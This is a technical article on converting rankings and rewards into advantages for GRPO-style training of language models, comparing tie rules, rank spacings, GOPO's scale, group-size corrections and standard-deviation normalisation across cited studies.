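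Each guess still adds 1/(4(K−1)²) to the variance of an answer's score, so A, B and C each have a standard deviation of 0.24. Declaring a three-way tie would give the same average scores without this noise. If the judge instead puts the three in a random strict order, the standard deviation rises to 0.27 because the errors in a ranking are linked. An answer wrongly placed first beats both of the others at once.

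Yu proves the general result for errors whose probability depends only on the size of the true difference between two answers, stays below one half, and doesn't increase as the difference grows. Under these conditions, a better answer never has a lower expected score than a worse one, and clear comparisons keep almost their full weight. The proof doesn't cover a judge that always picks the longer of two close answers, because such errors don't cancel out.

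The number of clear comparisons also matters. In the experiment with crash descriptions, the policy trained on the language model's rankings landed in 27% of episodes, compared with 92% when the comparisons came from the true objective. Yu attributes the gap to the many nearly equal failures early in training. But the language model also ordered only 78% of clearly different crashes correctly, and errors on clear pairs were the harmful kind in the simulation.

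### Treating close scores as ties

A reward model that gives continuous scores almost never produces an exact tie, so the trainer may want to treat small differences, such as 0.71 and 0.70, as ties. But two answers that each tie with a third may not tie with each other. With a margin of 0.05, scores of 0.70 and 0.78 both tie with 0.74 but not with each other, so no list of tiers can represent all three results.

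Rounding the scores produces valid tiers but separates close scores that fall on either side of a boundary. Starting a new tier only where neighbouring scores differ by more than the margin puts all three answers in one tier, even though the highest and lowest differ by 0.08. It is better to apply the margin to each pair without forming tiers, giving both answers half a point if their scores are within the margin. The three answers then get centred scores of −0.25, 0 and 0.25, which still sum to zero because the points in each pair add up to one.

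The trainer can set the margin by scoring the same answers several times. If repeated scores for one answer have a standard deviation of 0.03, the difference between the scores of two equally good answers has a standard deviation of 0.042. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a margin of 0.05 ties about three quarters of such pairs. It also ties about half of the pairs whose true difference is 0.05, so a wide margin discards real information. Random errors between close answers mostly add noise, so a narrow margin is usually enough. A wider one is worth considering if small differences tend to reflect length or style.

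*Range-GRPO* takes uncertainty into account without declaring ties. It represents each answer's reward by an interval intended to contain the true reward 90% of the time, and sets the width of the interval using a small set of answers with known rewards. For an interval with midpoint c and half-width h, the advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j\neq i}\frac{\lambda}{h_i+h_j+\lambda}\,(c_i-c_j)$$

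where λ is a positive constant. Wider intervals shrink the contribution of a comparison, whether or not the intervals overlap. With λ = 1, the intervals 0.50–0.56 and 0.55–0.61 overlap but keep 94% of their difference, while 0–0.4 and 0.6–1 don't overlap and keep only 71%. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no half-width can exceed 0.5 and, at this setting, no comparison loses more than half its weight.

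The table uses an example from Lee and colleagues with three answers and λ = 1. The last column shows the centred scores that would result from treating overlapping intervals as ties.

| Answer | Interval | Midpoints only | *Range-GRPO* | Overlaps as ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30–1.00 | 0.113 | 0.082 | 0 |
| B | 0.50–0.56 | −0.007 | 0.002 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.40–0.46 | −0.107 | −0.085 | −0.25 |

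With midpoints alone, B's advantage is slightly negative because A's high but very uncertain score raises the group's mean. *Range-GRPO* gives the comparison with A less weight, which makes B's advantage slightly positive. Treating overlapping intervals as ties puts B first, because B clearly beats C while A ties with both. B has the highest true reward in the illustration, at 0.56 compared with 0.54 for A, but A's interval is so wide that the true order could easily have been the reverse.

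Lee and colleagues tested the method on a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, using labelled mathematics problems and unlabelled questions from other subjects. It averaged 42.7% on mathematics benchmarks and 56.6% on other benchmarks. A rival method averaged 39.1% and 50.0%. It scales each answer's advantage according to the width of that answer's interval, so it can't change the advantage's sign. Each result comes from a single training run. None of the methods they compared treated overlapping intervals as ties.

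## Choosing the distance between ranks

A ranking fixes the order of the scores but not the distances between them, so the trainer has to choose the spacing. Without ties, half-point scoring spaces the places evenly, so moving up one place adds the same amount to the score anywhere in the list.

### Three ways to space five answers

Two common alternatives put the largest gap between the top two ranks. Exponential decay multiplies the score by a constant factor at each step down. A factor of 1/2, for example, gives 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16. Reciprocal spacing gives place r a score of 1/r, so the fifth answer gets 1/5. The table rescales each set of scores to run from 1 for A to 0 for E and then subtracts the mean. The percentages are each answer's share of the total push on the policy, ignoring signs.

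| Spacing | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.50 (33%) | 0.25 (17%) | 0 (0%) | −0.25 (17%) | −0.50 (33%) |
| Exponential, factor ½ | 0.65 (42%) | 0.12 (8%) | −0.15 (9%) | −0.28 (18%) | −0.35 (22%) |
| Reciprocal | 0.68 (46%) | 0.05 (4%) | −0.15 (11%) | −0.26 (18%) | −0.32 (22%) |

The scores sum to zero, so the total push toward some answers always equals the total push away from others. Linear spacing gives A two thirds of the upward push and B one third, while reciprocal spacing gives A 93% of it. Linear spacing doesn't push C, the middle answer, in either direction, but the other two spacings make it less likely.

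GRPO's standardisation doesn't undo the choice of spacing, because it rescales the scores without changing the relative sizes of the gaps between them. After standardisation, A's advantage is 1.41 with linear spacing, 1.80 with exponential and 1.87 with reciprocal.

### What a steeper spacing rewards

With linear spacing, an answer's average score is its win rate against the policy minus 0.5, so training reinforces any answer that wins more than half its comparisons. Steeper spacings raise that threshold. In groups of five without ties, an answer's average score becomes positive at a win rate of about 58% with the exponential scores in the table and about 59% with the reciprocal ones.

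The most extreme spacing gives 1 to the best answer and 0 to all others. An answer's average score is then its chance of beating all four opponents, which is its win rate to the fourth power. An answer with a win rate of 0.9 averages 0.66, while one with a win rate of 0.7 averages 0.24. Changing the spacing therefore changes what the policy is trained to maximise. Similarly, *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng, 2026) shows that, in training with verifiers, existing methods of reshaping GRPO's advantages implicitly maximise a substitute reward.

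Steep spacings also favour risk. Suppose one writing style always comes third of five, while another comes first half the time and last half the time. Linear spacing gives both styles an average of 0. Reciprocal spacing gives the steady style −0.15 and the erratic one 0.18, so the policy learns the erratic style. That may suit a system that samples many answers and shows the user only the best. There is more reason to put the large gap at the bottom for a chatbot that gives each user a single answer. The trainer can do this by reversing the formula, which gives the erratic style −0.18 and the steady one 0.15.

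A large gap between two ranks also magnifies any mistake the judge makes in ordering them. If A and B are so close that the judge orders them at random, each averages about 0.37 with either linear or reciprocal spacing. But in any single group, they score 0.50 and 0.25 with linear spacing and 0.68 and 0.05 with reciprocal, so the random difference between them is two and a half times as large with reciprocal spacing. At the bottom of the list, linear spacing magnifies mistakes more. Swapping D and E moves each score by 0.25 with linear spacing and by only 0.06 with reciprocal. A steep curve therefore makes most sense when the judge is reliable about first place and poor at ordering the weak answers.

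### One direct comparison of spacings

Jia and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that reads images and text, to answer questions about pictures and diagrams. They compared training with four conversions: half-points, exponential decay, evenly spaced tiers and reciprocal spacing. The main measure was reliability-conditioned accuracy, the share of questions on which the final answer is correct and a language model finds no conflict between that answer and the reasoning before it. Averaged over five benchmarks, it ranged from 53.24% to 54.72%, and half-points scored highest.

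A spread of 1.48 points is about what chance would produce. The test had 2,500 questions, 500 from each benchmark. If two of the trained models disagreed on a fifth of them, the difference between their scores would have a standard error of about 0.9 points, and the scores of four equally good models would typically span 1.3 points. Variation between training runs adds to that, and the researchers report no repeat runs. The result is therefore no reason to prefer half-points, but it doesn't rule out a real difference of two or three points between the best and worst spacing.

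The four formulas could differ less in this set-up than their curves suggest, because the judge ranked only correct answers and every correct answer also received the verifier's reward of 1. When a group has two correct answers and one is better, half-points, tiers and reciprocal spacing all give them 1 and 0 before centring. With three, the middle answer gets 0.5 from half-points and 0.25 from the reciprocal formula. Jia and colleagues don't state how fast their exponential scores decayed, which matters because a slow decay is nearly linear. For example, a factor of 0.9 per place gives five answers 1, 0.71, 0.45, 0.21 and 0.

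They conclude that the gain comes mainly from comparing answers side by side and that the exact spacing matters much less. This is convincing when the baseline is training on the verifier alone, which reached 47.4%, because even the weakest spacing was 5.8 points better. The evidence is weaker when the baseline is a judge that scored each answer separately, which reached 52.3%. The four spacings beat it by 0.9 to 2.4 points, so the choice of formula could account for more than half of the largest lead.

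In tests of one model on one kind of task, none of four reasonable curves made training much worse or much better. These results are weak evidence about essays or advice, where no verifier supplies part of the reward, and about steeper curves or larger groups. Linear spacing is still the sensible starting point for those cases, because its scores can be read as win rates and don't depend heavily on the judge's choice of winner.

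In *REATS* (2026), researchers trained a language model to combine time-series forecasts. They compared reciprocal, exponential and linear formulas under GRPO and preferred the reciprocal one. This is weaker evidence for reciprocal spacing of ranks than it sounds, because they applied the formulas to the size of each answer's error. A single outlier in error size can distort GRPO's advantages, a problem ranks don't have. Their linear formula also gave 0 to every error beyond a certain size, which linear spacing of ranks never does.

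### GOPO's scale from 2 to −2

Linear spacing still leaves the overall scale open. Group Ordinal Policy Optimization, or GOPO, the method of Choi and colleagues, sets the advantage of the answer in place r to

$$A = 2 - (r-1)\cdot\frac{4}{K-1}$$

Without ties, this is four times the centred score. Eight answers get scores of ±2, ±1.43, ±0.86 and ±0.29. Choi and colleagues chose the limits of ±2 to match two standard deviations of a standardised reward. GOPO uses these scores directly as advantages, without rescaling them.

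The paper gives no rule for equal rewards. If all eight answers were identical, a program that sorts the rewards would still give one of them 2 and another −2. Ties can occur even with a reward model, because the policy may write the same short answer twice, or close rewards may round to the same value in bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format whose values between 8 and 16 are 0.0625 apart. To use GOPO's scale with a judge that declares ties, one can multiply the centred scores by four.

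### What GOPO achieved

Choi and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, using eight answers per prompt. The tasks were summarising posts (TLDR), continuing conversations (UltraChat) and following precise instructions (IFEval). The same reward models scored the answers for GRPO and GOPO.

GPT-5 then compared answers from the two versions of each model after the same number of training steps, using five criteria such as helpfulness and correctness. GOPO's win rate ranged from 46% to 62% across tasks, model sizes, training steps and sampling temperatures, and was mostly between 50% and 60%. It was above 50% in about four fifths of the comparisons, more consistently for summaries than for conversations. On IFEval, where a program checks whether answers follow the instructions, the best versions of the two methods differed by less than a percentage point on 571 prompts,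 a gap that chance could easily explain.

GOPO's speed was the more striking result. The table shows when GOPO reached GRPO's final validation reward. For the summarising task, it also shows when GOPO had drifted as far from the original model as GRPO eventually did. Drift is measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which reflects how much the model's probabilities have changed.

| Task and model | GRPO's training steps | GOPO reaches the same reward | GOPO reaches the same drift |
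|---|---|---|---|
| TLDR, 1.7B | 500 | step 250 | step 275 |
| TLDR, 4B | 250 | step 125 | step 125 |
| TLDR, 8B | 200 | step 100 | step 100 |
| UltraChat, 4B | 250 | step 175 | – |
| UltraChat, 8B | 200 | step 125 | – |
| IFEval, 1.7B | 500 | step 300 | – |

GOPO needed half as many steps as GRPO for summaries and 60% to 70% as many for the other tasks. But in the summarising runs, it also drifted as far in about half the steps as GRPO did in its whole run, so for a given amount of drift, the two methods reached about the same reward. When GPT-5 compared the early GOPO summaries with GRPO's final ones, GOPO won 50% to 52% of the time, which is consistent with this.

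This affects how to read the win rates at equal steps, because GOPO had by then moved further from the original model than GRPO, and a policy that is further along will usually win. The stopping rule had a similar effect. Choi and colleagues stopped training the two larger models when the GOPO version had drifted as far as the smallest model did in 500 steps, and the GRPO version had not yet drifted that far.

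### Whether the larger scale explains the speed

GOPO's advantages are simply bigger than GRPO's. Standardisation makes the average squared advantage in a group equal to 1. For GOPO, the average is 16 times the variance of the centred scores:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_i A_i^2 = \frac{4(K+1)}{3(K-1)}$$

With eight answers this is 1.71, so a typical GOPO advantage is √1.71, or 1.31, times as large as a GRPO one. With four answers the average is 2.22. If the GRPO program calculates the standard deviation with K−1 in the denominator, the default in the machine-learning library PyTorch, GRPO's average with eight answers falls to 7/8 and the ratio of the two averages rises to 1.96.

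Choi and colleagues derive the first ratio and offer larger gradients as one reason for the faster convergence. Their theorem, however, concerns the gradient's random variation around its average. Multiplying every advantage by 1.31 scales the average gradient and the noise equally, so it makes the update larger without making its direction more accurate.

A rough calculation suggests that the scale of the advantages could account for much of the faster drift. If each update were a plain gradient step and drift followed a random walk, drift would grow in proportion to the number of steps times the average squared advantage. If GOPO's average squared advantage is 1.96 times GRPO's, GOPO would reach GRPO's final drift at steps 255, 128 and 102, close to the measured 275, 125 and 100. With a ratio of 1.71, the predictions are 292, 146 and 117. The agreement may be partly luck, because real updates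 don't follow a random walk.

A serious objection to this explanation is that a constant factor works like a higher learning rate only if the optimiser preserves it. *SocialRL* (2026) notes in its analysis of GRPO that a trainer can absorb a uniform rescaling into the learning rate, and for plain gradient steps the two are equivalent. But AdamW, the usual optimiser for language models, divides each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of its typical size, which almost cancels a constant factor. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026), for example, uses AdamW and no penalty for drift. In a run like that, advantages 31% larger would change very little.

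The scale of the advantages matters again when the objective includes a drift penalty, as the one shared by GOPO and GRPO does. Multiplying every advantage by 1.31 has the same effect on the direction of the update as cutting the penalty by 24%, so the policy can drift further even with AdamW. If the penalty was too weak to matter and the optimiser cancelled the scale, the faster drift would need another cause. For example, successive rank-based updates might agree more closely in direction, which would be a real benefit of using ranks.

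Removing the difference in scale leaves only a difference in shape, which may be small. The table shows the advantages of the top four of eight answers; the bottom four have the same values with the opposite sign. In the last row, the rewards are spaced like the average values of eight sorted draws from a normal distribution.

| Advantage | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOPO | 2.00 | 1.43 | 0.86 | 0.29 |
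| Ranks, standardised | 1.53 | 1.09 | 0.65 | 0.22 |
| Bell-shaped rewards, standardised | 1.64 | 0.98 | 0.55 | 0.18 |

The last two rows are nearly the same. Ranks would change the update much more in groups with an outlier or a lopsided spread, so any benefit from ranks beyond their effect on scale probably comes from those groups. Counting how often such groups occur would be an easy first check.

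The decisive control is to train with standardised ranks, which run from 1.53 to −1.53 in a group of eight (or 1.43 to −1.43 if the GRPO program divides by K−1), and keep everything else as in the GRPO run. Without ties, GRPO and GOPO each give every prompt the same total squared advantage, so one constant matches their scales in all groups. A second run should use ordinary GRPO with its advantages multiplied by that constant, which is 1.31, or 1.40 in the K−1 case. GOPO's faster learning came from its scale if this second run catches up with it, and from the ranks if standardised ranks still learn faster than ordinary GRPO.

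Both runs need several random seeds, and tuning the learning rate separately for each method would make the comparison fairer. Plotting reward against drift as well as against steps would show whether one method gains more reward for the same change to the model. Choi and colleagues compared GRPO only with the full scale from 2 to −2, so their results can't separate the two explanations. A trainer replacing standardised rewards with ranks in a working GRPO set-up should therefore begin with standardised ranks, which keep the existing learning rate and drift penalty meaningful.

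## Keeping scores comparable when groups differ in size

The GOPO calculations assumed eight ranked answers for every prompt, but in many training runs the number varies. Jia and colleagues, for example, sample eight answers to each problem and rank only the correct ones. If the model solves a problem half the time, 93% of its groups contain two to six correct answers. If it solves a problem a quarter of the time, the most common number of correct answers is two, and 37% of groups have fewer than two, too few to rank.

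Groups also shrink when an answer hits the length limit or a tool call fails and, in Yu's multi-step tasks, as attempts finish.

A trainer may also vary group size on purpose, because hard problems need more samples. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, calculated how many answers GRPO needs per problem when a verifier marks them right or wrong. To get 95% of the average update from a very large group, a problem that the model solves half the time needs 11 answers, and one that it solves 5% of the time needs 69. The training program should choose the number from the model's past results on that problem. If it instead stops sampling as soon as it finds a good answer, it always compares that answer with the poor ones before it, and the good answer's score is too high on average.

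### Why the divisor is K−1

The half-point score divides an answer's points by K−1. The table compares this with the raw points and with dividing by K, for an answer that beats 90% of the policy's answers.

| | Top score, K = 2 | K = 4 | K = 8 | Good answer's average, K = 2 | K = 4 | K = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw points | 1 | 3 | 7 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 6.3 |
| Points divided by K | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.875 | 0.45 | 0.675 | 0.79 |
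| Points divided by K−1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Dividing points by K−1, where K is the group size and is at least 2, is the only way to keep the score range and an answer's expected score the same at every size, with a top score of 1. An answer with win rate w earns (K−1)w points on average, so its expected score is constant only if the divisor is proportional to K−1. A top score of 1 then requires the divisor to be exactly K−1.

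Subtracting the group's mean from ordinary rewards scales the expected update by (K−1)/K, where K is the group size. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, show that this leaves the update's direction unchanged. Bay and Yearick note that the learning rate can absorb this factor, but that works only if all groups have the same size. With mixed sizes, the trainer should multiply mean-subtracted rewards by K/(K−1). Centred scores don't need this correction, because each one compares an answer only with the others in its group.

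### Equal range, unequal strength

A fixed range doesn't make scores equally strong or equally reliable. Without ties, the variance formula for half-point scores simplifies to a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{K+1}{12(K-1)}}$$

Without ties, the standard deviation of win rates within a group is 0.5 for two answers and falls towards 0.289 as the group grows. The extra spread in small groups is noise. Suppose the judge makes no errors and the policy never writes two equally good answers. The true win rates of its answers are then spread evenly between 0 and 1, which gives a variance of 1/12. The rest of the variance comes from which opponents the policy happened to sample, and in a group of K answers it makes up 2/(K+1) of the total.

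| K | Standard deviation | Share of variance due to luck | Sum of absolute scores | Average absolute score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 67% | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.373 | 40% | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0.327 | 22% | 2.29 | 0.29 |
| 16 | 0.307 | 12% | 4.27 | 0.27 |

The winner of a pair and the winner of a group of eight both score 0.5, but winning the group is much stronger evidence that the answer is good. Under the same assumptions, the winner of a pair has an average true win rate of 0.67, and the winner of eight has one of 0.89. An average answer always scores 0.5 or −0.5 in a pair, while in a group of eight its score has a standard deviation of only 0.19.

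### Averaging per prompt or summing over answers

Which of the table's last two columns matters depends on how the training program combines answers. GRPO's original objective averages over the answers to each prompt and then over prompts, so a pair pushes the policy with an average strength of 0.50 and a group of eight with 0.29. If the program instead sums or averages over all the answers in the batch, a group's influence depends on its total push, which is 1 for the pair and 2.29 for the group of eight.

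Averaging per prompt gives every prompt the same *expected* update, however many answers it has, because an answer's expected score doesn't depend on the group size K. The stronger update from a pair of answers is noise, which averages out over many steps. Summing gives a prompt with eight answers four times the expected weight of a prompt with two. This reduces noise, because scores from larger groups are more reliable. But if the trainer ranks only correct answers, summing also gives more weight to problems the model already solves easily, because those have the largest groups.

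Filtering can cause this kind of weighting by accident. Suppose eight answers stay in the group but only two are correct, and the other six get a ranking reward of 0. Averaging over all eight gives a push of 0.125, compared with 0.29 when all eight are correct. To weight problems equally, the program must divide the ranking part of the update by the number of *ranked* answers. Some programs average over all tokens in the batch, which gives extra weight to prompts with long answers and to prompts with many answers.

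### What dividing by the standard deviation does

GRPO divides by each group's standard deviation, which brings groups of different sizes to a common scale. The top answer in a strict ranking gets an advantage of 1 in a pair, 1.34 in a group of four and 1.53 in a group of eight. Giving top answers a smaller advantage in small groups makes sense, because those results are less reliable.

The effect is much less sensible when answers tie. If one answer beats seven tied ones, the centred scores are 0.5 and −0.071, and their standard deviation is only 0.189. Dividing by it gives 2.65 and −0.38. The winner's advantage is √7, the largest possible in a group of eight, even though the judge only separated one answer from the rest. If that difference is doubtful, a slightly stricter judge would have declared an eight-way tie, and every advantage would have been 0.

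With two tiers, standardisation also makes the advantages independent of the conversion formula. If t of the K answers are in the top tier, each of them gets an advantage of √((K−t)/t) and each of the others gets −√(t/(K−t)), whatever numbers the formula assigned to the two tiers. Half-points, evenly spaced tiers, reciprocal spacing and a verifier that marks the top tier 1 and the bottom tier 0 therefore all give the same result.

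So Bay and Yearick's results for verifiers also apply to two-tier rankings. They prove that the group's whole update is the difference between the average log-probability gradients of its two tiers, multiplied by the standard deviation of the 0/1 marks, √(t(K−t))/K. If the scores aren't divided by their standard deviation, the multiplier is proportional to the square of that number. The table shows this for a group of eight.

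| Answers in top tier | Centred scores | Standardised | Multiplier relative to an even split, undivided | Multiplier relative to an even split, divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 and −0.07 | 2.65 and −0.38 | 44% | 66% |
| 2 | 0.43 and −0.14 | 1.73 and −0.58 | 75% | 87% |
| 4 | 0.29 and −0.29 | 1.00 and −1.00 | 100% | 100% |
| 7 | 0.07 and −0.50 | 0.38 and −2.65 | 44% | 66% |

Nearly unanimous groups get smaller advantages on average than evenly split ones. Ignoring signs, the average is 0.66 in a 7–1 split and 1 in an even one. Dividing by the standard deviation narrows this gap but doesn't reverse it. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, warns that nearly unanimous groups get larger advantages, but that is true only of the one answer that differs from the rest.

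### How much weight moves between prompts

Dividing by each group's standard deviation shifts weight towards very easy and very hard problems, because their groups usually contain nearly all successes or nearly all failures. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls this question-level difficulty bias. For a pass-or-fail verifier and very large groups, the extra weight is 1/√(p(1−p)), where p is the model's success rate. A problem solved 5% of the time therefore gets 2.3 times the extra weight of one solved half the time.

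Bay and Yearick applied their formulas to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems with measured success rates. Standardisation raised extreme problems' share of the total gradient from 13.9% to 24.7%.

In groups of eight, the shift is smaller than the large-group formula suggests. By their calculation, the average update with groups of eight is only 54% of the large-group update at a success rate of 5%, because most such groups contain no correct answer. At a success rate of 50%, it is 93%. These figures imply that the harder problem gets about 25% of the easier one's average update with the division and 19% without it.

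Measurements from a real training run also show a modest effect. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026), a study of problems on which models seem to make no progress, also used groups of eight. When a group contained both correct and incorrect answers, the average multiplier from the division was 2.84 for hard problems and 2.43 for easy ones, a difference of 17%. The frequency of such groups differed much more. Each hard problem contributed to an average of 2.14 training steps per run, and each easy one to 5.26.

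Half-point scores, like a verifier's marks, limit the distortion, whereas continuous rewards do not. In a group of eight that isn't completely tied, the standard deviation of half-point scores lies between 0.189 and 0.327. Dividing by it can therefore scale two such groups differently by a factor of at most 1.73.

### Tiny gaps between continuous rewards

The rewards 0.501, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.499 have exactly the same standardised advantages as 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, although the differences within the first group may be only a reward model's random error.

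Wei and colleagues measured how much standard deviations can differ in simulated control tasks. In one version of Pendulum, in which a motor swings a pole up and balances it, they calculated the standard deviation of rewards across 16 attempts from each start position. The 95th percentile of these standard deviations was 22 times the 5th early in training and 657 times the 5th later. GRPO did worse on this task when it divided by the standard deviation than when it didn't. In every other setting they tested, average scores with and without the division differed by at most 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a shorter version of Pendulum, the ratio reached 300,000, but the division did no harm because the task was so easy that GRPO learned it either way with four attempts per update.

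*Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) attributes a failure in training image generators to tiny gaps between reward scores. The researchers trained the open model FLUX.1-dev with reward models that score each image separately, and the scores kept rising while the images got worse. One reward model led to oversaturated colours and another to unnaturally dark pictures. The reward models gave similar images almost identical scores, and GRPO's division magnified the differences, which the researchers call an illusory advantage.

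Their derivation shows that the gradient contains the factor 1/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The update stays bounded as σ shrinks, because the differences between rewards shrink too. The problem is that a group whose reward differences are mostly noise changes the policy as much as a group with real differences.

*Pref-GRPO* replaces the scores with win rates. A judge compares every pair among eight images, and each image's reward is its number of wins divided by seven. GRPO then standardises these rewards as usual. The table shows the results on UniGenBench, the researchers' own benchmark of how well images match their prompts.

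| Training reward | Overall | Text in images | Logical reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 61.30 | 32.18 | 30.91 |
| HPSv2 scores | 58.77 | 31.32 | 28.18 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 | 34.44 | 32.05 |
| Win rates (*Pref-GRPO*) | 69.46 | 47.13 | 44.09 |

The gain also appeared on T2I-CompBench, an outside benchmark, where training on win rates reached 51.85 and training on UnifiedReward scores reached 50.20. These results favour comparing images, but they don't establish that smaller inflation caused the improvement. The researchers say win rates help by spreading the rewards further apart, but the later standardisation cancels any change in overall spread. Win rates from forced choices can also inflate trivial differences, giving one of eight nearly identical images a 1 and another a 0.

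Better verdicts are a more likely explanation. UnifiedReward-Think, a model that generates reasoning before each verdict, judged the pairs, while other models produced the separate scores, so the experiment changed both the judge and the form of the reward. Training on the same separate scores without the division would test the inflation explanation directly.

### Noisy ratings

A single wrong rating can distort the advantages of a whole group. In *ODRPO*, Patel, Wang and Dhillon (2026) had a 30-billion-parameter language model rate eight answers to each of 1,000 prompts on a scale from 1 to 10, rating every answer 16 times. They measured how well the 16 rankings agreed using Kendall's W, which is 0 for no agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The median W was 0.614, and they suggest that stable training needs about 0.9. In the worst cases, repeated ratings of the same answer had a standard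 deviation of about 4.5.

ODRPO splits a rating into yes-or-no tests of whether it is at least 2, at least 3, and so on up to 10. It standardises the results of each test separately, then adds the standardised results. Two optional weighting schemes reduce the influence of tests that almost every answer passes or fails. Finally, it normalises the totals over the whole batch.

Suppose two answers deserve an 8, four a 7 and two a 6, but the judge mistakenly gives one of the 7s a 1. The table shows the advantages before and after the mistake. The figures for ODRPO leave out its weights and the final batch step.

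| | Rated 8 | Rated 7 | Rated 6 | Misjudged answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, before | 1.41 | 0 | −1.41 | 0 |
| GRPO, after | 0.83 | 0.36 | −0.12 | −2.49 |
| ODRPO, before | 2.31 | 0 | −2.31 | 0 |
| ODRPO, after | 4.40 | 2.09 | 0.02 | −15.10 |
| Centred score, before | 0.43 | 0 | −0.43 | 0 |
| Centred score, after | 0.43 | 0.07 | −0.29 | −0.50 |

With GRPO, the mistake shrinks the gap between the 8s and the 6s to a third of its original size. ODRPO preserves 95% of the gap but gives the misjudged answer a very large penalty. The variant that gives less weight to tests below the group's median rating makes this penalty much smaller. Centred scores preserve 83% of the gap, and no mistake can push an answer below −0.5.

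ODRPO's measured gains were modest. The average over three benchmarks rose from 46.9% with GRPO to 48.1% with ODRPO's better variant for a 7-billion-parameter model, and from 44.2% to 44.9% for a 4-billion-parameter model. On AlpacaEval, one of the three benchmarks, the larger model's win rate rose from 56.9% to 58.1%. With 805 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so chance could explain the difference.

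ODRPO's results are more encouraging in a comparison with repeated ratings. Patel and colleagues also tested MaxRL, which divides by the group's mean reward instead of its standard deviation. MaxRL reached 53.2% on AlpacaEval with one rating per answer and 54.6% when it used the most common of 16 ratings for each answer. The ODRPO version reached 57.2% with one rating per answer. The researchers didn't compare ODRPO with converting the ratings to ranks, which also limits the effect of an extreme rating.

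### Leaving out the division

To avoid these side effects, a trainer can change the divisor, the weight of each group or the minimum group size. The table compares the winner's advantage in three kinds of group under several rules. To remove differences in overall scale, each row is scaled so that the winner of a strict ranking of eight has an advantage of 1.

| Rule | Winner of a pair | Winner of a strict ranking of eight | Winner ahead of seven tied answers |
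|---|---|---|---|
| No division, or one divisor for the whole batch | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Group's standard deviation | 0.65 | 1 | 1.73 |
| Group's standard deviation, but at least 0.25 | 0.65 | 1 | 1.31 |
| Standard deviation of a strict ranking of the same size | 0.65 | 1 | 1 |
| No division, weight (K−1)/(K+1) | 0.43 | 1 | 1 |

The simplest option is to only subtract the mean, as in Dr. GRPO, which Liu, Chen and colleagues introduced. For centred scores, this preserves the link with win rates and gives less influence to groups in which the judge found few differences.

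The Dr. GRPO experiment gives little evidence about the effect of removing the standard deviation, because Dr. GRPO makes two changes at once. It stops dividing scores by the standard deviation, and it also stops dividing each answer's loss by the answer's length. In training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, Dr. GRPO kept wrong answers much shorter than GRPO did while maintaining accuracy. This follows naturally from the second change, since dividing by length penalises long wrong answers less per token.

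Other studies tested the division on its own, with mixed results. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) used Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. Leaving out the division raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy from 60% to 85% but lowered a 3-billion-parameter model's from 86% to 84%. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) reports an average gain of 0.06 on a measure of how faithfully a model expresses its uncertainty. *Magistral* (2025), a report on Mistral's reasoning model, found no significant difference between dividing by the group's standard deviation, normalising over a minibatch and not normalising at all.

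The case for not dividing by the standard deviation is stronger when rewards are finely graded. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) points out that GRPO gives rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 similar advantages to rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. Subtracting the mean and multiplying by a fixed factor of 6 led to faster learning and a higher peak reward than standardisation did.

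The main argument for keeping the division is that it helps with the hardest problems. Bay and Yearick simulated training on 6,000 prompts, each with its own adjustable probability of success. GRPO improved success on the hardest prompts, while Dr. GRPO made almost no progress on them. But the simulation didn't include a language model, which can get better at one problem by learning to solve another. The argument is also weaker for rankings of quality, where a group may be lopsided because of one doubtful preference rather than a rare, verified solution to a hard problem.

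Without the division, advantages are also smaller. For a strict ranking of eight, multiplying the centred scores by 3 brings them close to the scale of standardised advantages, so the trainer can keep the existing drift penalty.

### One divisor for the whole batch

Dividing every advantage in a batch by the same number keeps the relative weights of the groups while controlling the overall scale. *SeeUPO* (2026), on reinforcement learning for agents, proves that dividing by a batch-wide constant doesn't change the best policy for each update in its analysis. Divisors that differ between prompts break its convergence guarantee. Yu also divides by the batch's standard deviation but doesn't subtract a mean again, because the comparison scores already sum to zero.

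In *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared the two divisors on mathematics problems, using models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. They always subtracted the group's mean. Dividing by the batch's standard deviation gave clearly higher accuracy than dividing by the group's.

*Harnessing the Power of Reinforcement Learning for Language-Model-Based Information Retriever* (2025) found batch normalisation almost useless for retrieval, because the difficulty of each query dominated the advantages. This seems to contradict the point above, but the study tested a different kind of normalisation, which subtracts the batch's mean and so makes all answers to an easy query look good. Subtracting the group's mean avoids this problem, and doing that and then rescaling worked best in the study.

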